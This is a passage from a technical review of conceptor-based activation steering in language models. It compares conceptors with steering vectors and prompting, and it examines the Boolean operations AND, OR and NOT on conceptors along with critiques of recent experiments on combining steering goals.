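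| Wins against unsteered text (%) | Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | Average of six poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 55.5 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Conceptor with one direction | 58.4 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| Adding DiffMean | 16.3 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Adding the overall mean | 15.0 | 15.8 | 14.4 |
| Amplifying along the DiffMean line | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Asking in the prompt | 83.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
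| Eight examples in the prompt | 79.8 | 86.7 | 75.1 |

Both conceptors beat all three mean-based methods for every model and pole. This is the best evidence so far that conceptor steering can outperform adding steering vectors on open-ended text. However, asking the model for stronger expression worked much better than either conceptor.

The additive scores may understate what addition can do. A vector that points toward positive sentiment should win often on positive inputs and rarely on negative ones, as it did in the May table (0.64 and 0.16). Here it scored 16.3% and 12.9%, which are close enough to suggest that the vector had little effect because it was too weak or applied at the wrong layer. Robertson and colleagues argue that single vectors often perform poorly because the search missed a good combination of layer and strength. They also found that steering tended to be weaker, even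 after a thorough search, for concepts whose best direction changes with the context.

Discarding all but the conceptor's largest direction raised the average by three points. This also counts against the original argument for the method, which was that conceptors help because they preserve the shape of the whole cloud of activations. If that were so, discarding the other directions should have lowered the average.

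A more likely cause is the centre of the cloud. In this experiment, the filter acts on the activation's distance from the training mean c and blends the result with the original:

h′ = (1 − β)h + β(c + C(h − c))

This pulls the activation toward c in directions where C is close to zero. When C has only one direction left, it pulls almost the whole activation toward c. The researchers collected the training activations after showing the model eight examples of intensified responses, so c probably contains much of the instruction to intensify. The obvious control is to set C to zero and keep the pull toward c, but the November comparison omits it, and the 2024 work omitted essentially the same control.

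Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, did set C to zero, though for a different rule. They aimed to suppress traits such as sycophancy with I − C, which shrinks the directions that C keeps:

h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the average activation for the trait. The experiments used β = 2 and α = 0.05, the settings from the GPT-J work. On the Qwen and Llama models, no factor of C exceeded 0.17, so the rule enlarged every direction by a factor of at least 1.66, although it was meant to suppress.

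They then compared 480 pairs of responses with and without C, over three models and four traits. In all 12 combinations, the confidence interval for the difference in trait score included zero. This doesn't prove that C had no effect. A larger aperture would give C more influence, but they generated no text at larger apertures. The result does show that an aperture chosen for one model can leave the conceptor with almost no influence in another.

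### Cleaning a vector with covariance

A conceptor keeps the directions in which the training activations are large, whatever the reason. Some of these directions may reflect the topic or style of the sentences. Matched pairs help a DiffMean vector, because subtracting the activations for "I feel bad today" from those for "I feel great today" removes much of what the sentences share. A bipolar conceptor pools the activations from both sentences, so it keeps their common content.

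Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, raise this objection against methods that use the spread of activations without separating the concept from incidental variation. Their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), uses that spread to clean a vector, which it then adds in the usual way. They first collect activations for the target concept and for several others, and measure everything from the average of all the concepts' means. They then compute

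A = Sₜ − rS̄

where Sₜ is the correlation matrix for the target, S̄ is the average correlation matrix for the other concepts, and r sets how heavily to penalise shared variation. The largest eigenvalues of A belong to directions in which the target varies much more than the others do. CCS projects the target's mean onto a few of these directions and discards the rest. A conceptor has a counterpart to Sₜ but nothing that corresponds to S̄.

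To test whether this removes unwanted topics, Xenos and colleagues built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one planted topic. The uncleaned vector's score on AxBench, a steering benchmark rated from 0 to 2, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector's score fell by 12%, to 0.543. That vector was nearly perpendicular to the planted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.07, compared with 0.85 for the uncleaned vector.

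CCS also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. Its lead over the next best method was 48% to 70% on AxBench and 13% to 27% on a test of emotions. In a blind study with 23 human raters, it won 58% to 67% of the comparisons with each baseline. Prompting did better than CCS on AxBench, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 for CCS on Llama 3.1 8B, but worse on the other three benchmarks.

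None of the six methods is a conceptor, and the November comparison does not include CCS, so neither set of results ranks CCS against conceptor steering. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues checked whether their conceptors capture anything beyond topic. They fitted 20 directions to sentences that express a concept and 20 to neutral sentences on the same topics, then measured how much of the difference between the poles each set captured on a new topic. For sentiment on Gemma 2B, the directions fitted to concept sentences captured 36% and those fitted to neutral sentences captured 10% to 12%. The conceptors therefore capture something of the concept itself, but most of the difference on a new topic lay outside the 20 directions.

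## Combining steering goals with AND, OR and NOT

A user may want to steer a model toward two goals at once, or toward one concept without another. With steering vectors, people usually do this by adding or subtracting the vectors. Jaeger defined AND, OR and NOT for conceptors in 2014. NOT and OR are easy to apply to language models, but AND is harder because the activations collected for two goals may have almost no direction in common.

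### Definitions

NOT is the operation that other researchers later used to remove bias from word vectors:

NOT C = I − C

OR comes from merging data. If a network alternates at random between two patterns, its correlation matrix is the average of the patterns' matrices R₁ and R₂. Jaeger dropped the division by two and defined OR as the conceptor of the sum:

C₁ OR C₂ = (R₁ + R₂)(R₁ + R₂ + α⁻²I)⁻¹

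AND follows from NOT and OR by de Morgan's law, a rule of ordinary logic under which "A and B" means the same as "not (not A or not B)". The conceptor formula can also take the form C = I − (I + α²R)⁻¹, so that I + α²R = (I − C)⁻¹. Substituting this for both matrices removes R from the definition of OR:

C₁ OR C₂ = I − ((I − C₁)⁻¹ + (I − C₂)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Putting I − C₁ and I − C₂ in place of C₁ and C₂ gives NOT C₁ OR NOT C₂. Subtracting the result from I gives

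C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

These forms contain only the conceptors, so a user can combine two finished matrices without the activations behind them.

Postmus and Abreu misprint de Morgan's law as a AND b = NOT (a OR b), but NOT (a OR b) means "neither a nor b". Their final formula for AND is correct. They also describe NOT C as the conceptor of R⁻¹ at the same aperture, which equals I − C only when α = 1. At α = 0.1, both C and I − C scale a direction with λ = 100 by 0.5, but the conceptor of R⁻¹ scales it by 0.0001. I − C is the conceptor of α⁻⁴R⁻¹ at the same aperture.

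### One shared direction

If two conceptors share an axis, the result of each operation along that axis depends only on their factors there. The rules are simplest when each factor s is written as the ratio s/(1 − s), which equals α²λ. OR adds the two ratios, NOT inverts a ratio, and AND adds the inverted ratios and inverts the sum. For example, factors of 0.9 and 0.8 have ratios of 9 and 4. OR gives a ratio of 13, which is a factor of 13/14 (about 0.93), and AND gives a ratio of 36/13, which is a factor of 36/49 (about 0.73).

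| Factor in C₁ | Factor in C₂ | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

In the first two rows, as in ordinary logic, AND keeps the direction only if both conceptors do, and OR keeps it if either does. The third row departs from ordinary logic, where "A and A" means the same as "A". Jaeger proves that C AND C is C with its aperture divided by √2, and C OR C is C with its aperture multiplied by √2. The shrinkage from AND grows as more conceptors are combined. Ten conceptors that each scale a direction by 0.8 together scale it by only 0.29, so a combined conceptor may need a larger aperture or strength than its parts.

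C OR C does not equal C because the definition of OR leaves out a division by two. With the division, C OR C would equal C, but OR with the zero matrix would shrink C, and the result of combining three conceptors with OR would depend on how they were grouped.

### Which laws hold

Conceptors obey several laws of Boolean logic. Jaeger proves that de Morgan's rules hold, that order and grouping make no difference within a chain of ANDs or a chain of ORs, and that a double NOT restores the original conceptor. Under AND and OR, the identity matrix behaves like "true" and the zero matrix like "false".

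Two other laws fail. Under absorption, A AND (A OR B) equals A, and under distributivity, A AND (B OR C) equals (A AND B) OR (A AND C). With every factor at 0.5, the left side of both equations is 0.4 and the right side is 0.5. Two expressions that are equivalent in ordinary logic can therefore steer a model differently.

The contradiction C AND NOT C isn't always zero either, though it should be. A direction with a factor of 0.5 in C has a factor of one third in the result.

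Ordinary projections, whose factors are all 0 or 1, do satisfy absorption, and combining one with itself changes nothing. Distributivity still fails when the directions differ. For three different lines A, B and C in a plane, B OR C is the whole plane, so A AND (B OR C) is A. But A shares only the origin with B and with C, so (A AND B) OR (A AND C) is zero.

The imperfect logic was still useful for classification. Jaeger used it to identify which of nine men was speaking from recordings of a Japanese vowel sequence, which he fed to a random network of ten neurons. For each speaker, he computed a conceptor C from that man's recordings and a second conceptor N by applying NOT to the OR of the other eight speakers' conceptors. He then measured how well a new recording fitted each matrix and chose the speaker whose two matrices had the highest total fit. Across 50 random networks, this method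 averaged 3.4 errors on 370 test recordings, compared with 8.4 using C alone and 5.9 using N alone. The best methods of the time made between 4 and 10.

### Conceptors without an inverse

The formula for AND requires C₁⁻¹ and C₂⁻¹. A conceptor built from 100 activations in GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions has at least 3,996 factors of zero, so it has no inverse. Jaeger met the same case with his five-step sequences. He replaced each zero factor with a small number δ, applied the formula and took the limit as δ goes to zero. The result is

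C₁ AND C₂ = (P(C₁† + C₂† − I)P)†

Here † marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero factors and leaves zeros unchanged. P projects onto the directions in both conceptors' spans.

This definition counts a direction as shared only if it lies exactly in both spans. For two lines through the origin, AND gives zero even if they are only one degree apart. Similarly, two 100-dimensional spans in a 4,096-dimensional space meet only at the origin unless the data have some exact common structure. The AND of the two conceptors is then the zero matrix, however similar the two tasks are.

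A program that stops at a small positive δ gives an answer that differs from the limit and depends on δ. For example, suppose two conceptors in a plane each have factors of 0.9 and δ, and their main directions differ by 10 degrees. With δ = 0.01, AND scales the line midway between those directions by 0.37. With δ = 0.001 it scales that line by 0.06, and in the limit by 0. If the directions coincided, the factor would be 0.82. Rounding errors can have the same effect as a positive δ, because a computed factor that should be zero is often a tiny nonzero number.

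Postmus and Abreu give only the formula with ordinary inverses for AND, as does *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*. Their AND results may therefore have depended as much on δ, or on the tolerance below which a program treats a factor as zero, as on the aperture.

OR and NOT don't have this problem. OR keeps every direction that either conceptor keeps, up to 200 in this example, and NOT needs no inverse. AND-NOT, which keeps one concept while suppressing another, is also safe if the program uses Jaeger's definition. At any finite aperture, every factor of C₂ is below 1, so NOT C₂ has no factor of zero. C₁ AND NOT C₂ therefore covers the whole span of C₁ and shrinks only the parts that C₂ also keeps, by an amount that depends on the aperture. If a shared direction has a factor of 0.98 in both conceptors, AND-NOT reduces it to 0.02. If the factor is 0.17 in both, AND-NOT reduces it only to 0.16,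 barely less than with C₁ alone.

### Combined word functions in 2024

The thesis behind the paper by Postmus and Abreu includes a small trial of steering with a combined conceptor, motivated by earlier research in which adding steering vectors together had not worked reliably. The trial used OR to combine GPT-J's conceptors for plurals and capitalisation. The task was to turn a singular noun into a capitalised plural, using word pairs written by GPT-4o. The combined conceptor was almost twice as accurate as the sum of the two steering vectors.

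For the paper, Postmus and Abreu switched to AND and tested three composite tasks, again with word pairs from GPT-4o. One of them combined antonyms with translation from English to French. They compared four ways of steering:

- the AND of the two conceptors for the separate functions
- the average of the two steering vectors for the separate functions
- a conceptor computed from demonstrations of the composite task
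- a steering vector computed from the same composite demonstrations

Combining conceptors with AND beat averaging steering vectors on all three tasks. It beat a steering vector computed directly on the composite task only for French antonyms, whereas a conceptor computed directly on the composite task did so on all three. A user who has demonstrations of the composite task therefore has little reason to combine separate conceptors.

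The averaged vectors were a weak baseline. The formula for them includes no mean-centring, so each vector contains the offset b that all the model's activations share, plus a part t specific to its task. The average of two such vectors is b + (t₁ + t₂)/2, which keeps the offset at full strength but halves each task-specific part. Doubling the steering strength would restore those parts but also double the offset. In the same paper, centring alone raised the accuracy of additive steering on country capitals from 32% to 64%. Comparing AND with the sum of two centred vectors would be a better test of whether AND has an advantage.

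It is also unclear which operation suits a composite task. The thesis used OR and the paper used AND for the same kind of goal, and neither compares the two on one task. Extending the earlier two-dimensional example to three dimensions suggests that OR is the more natural choice. Suppose that demonstrations of one task give activations near (10, 3, 0) and demonstrations of another give activations near (10, 0, 3). The main direction of the OR conceptor is the line through (20, 3, 3). Projecting a bare prompt's activation, (10, 0, 0), onto that line gives about (9.6, 1.4, 1.4), which includes about half of each task's shift. The averaged vector, (10, 1.5, 1.5), has almost the same proportions. The exact form of AND gives zero, because the lines through the two tasks' activations meet only at the origin.

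A zero matrix would have erased the activation, so it could not have produced French antonyms. The AND conceptors in the experiment must therefore have been nonzero, probably because the calculation treated nearly shared directions as shared.

### Two concepts at once in 2026

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* tested AND and AND-NOT on two pairs of concepts: politics with sentiment, and views on abortion with views on LGBTQ rights. The tests used bipolar conceptors on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each pair, the team wrote 300 questions, such as what the federal government's top priority should be. Each question had four answers in random order. One answer expressed both concepts, one only the first, one only the second and one neither. The team measured the probability the model gave each answer letter and did not have it generate text.

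The researchers chose the pairs by how much their activations overlap. For each concept they took the ten largest directions of its activations, as the columns of a matrix V, and computed

overlap = ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖²/10

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. It was about 0.19 for politics and sentiment and about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. (An appendix gives 0.28 and 0.53, measured at layer 15.) AND keeps only what both conceptors keep, so the team expected it to be nearly empty for the first pair and informative for the second.

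The overlap of 0.19 is small but far above the average of about 0.004 for two random sets of ten directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. Much of the 0.19 may come from the offset common to all text, because the conceptors are computed without subtracting a mean. If that offset accounts for one of the ten directions in each set, it contributes 0.10 by itself. The overlap also doesn't determine what an exact AND would keep. At an overlap of 0.50, AND keeps five directions if five coincide and the other five are perpendicular, but it keeps none if all ten pairs are 45 degrees apart.

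The table shows the average probability of the answer that each conceptor was meant to favour, using the best settings for each method:

| Conceptor | Intended answer | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
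| Abortion | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| LGBTQ rights | LGBTQ only | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Every shift is in the intended direction, but AND raised the probability of "both" by about the same amount for the low-overlap pair (0.06) as for the high-overlap pair (0.05). In the low-overlap pair, the model did not choose "both" more often, and the probability of "political only" also rose, from 0.28 to 0.31. With only two pairs, which also differ in subject, the comparison can't establish whether overlap affects how well AND works.

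If the AND of politics and sentiment was close to zero, its effect needs an explanation other than those two concepts. Under the interpolation rule, a zero conceptor only multiplies the activation by 1 − β. Shrinking the activation could change the answers by itself, because whatever later layers add would then make up a larger share of the total. Steering with C set to zero would measure that effect.

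AND-NOT has better support, at least for the second pair. The probability of "abortion only" rose from 0.20 to 0.27, while that of "LGBTQ only" fell from 0.31 to 0.22, as expected if the conceptor suppressed LGBTQ rights. The share of questions on which the model chose "abortion only" rose from 19% to 30%. However, the abortion conceptor alone raised the probability of "abortion only" to 0.25, so most of that gain did not require NOT.

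For the first pair, AND-NOT raised the probability of "sentiment only" to 0.33 but did not suppress politics. The two answers with political content had a combined probability of about 0.55, compared with 0.54 before steering. The increase for "sentiment only" came from the neutral answer, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12.

These tests include no baseline that adds or subtracts steering vectors. The team argues that methods based on single directions cannot combine concepts in a principled way, but a simple baseline would be easy to build. Each concept's vector would be its average activation minus the average for neutral text. The sum of the two vectors could represent "both", and the abortion vector minus its component along the LGBTQ vector could represent "abortion only". Without that comparison, the results show that combined conceptors can shift a model's answers, but not that they do so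 better than combined vectors.
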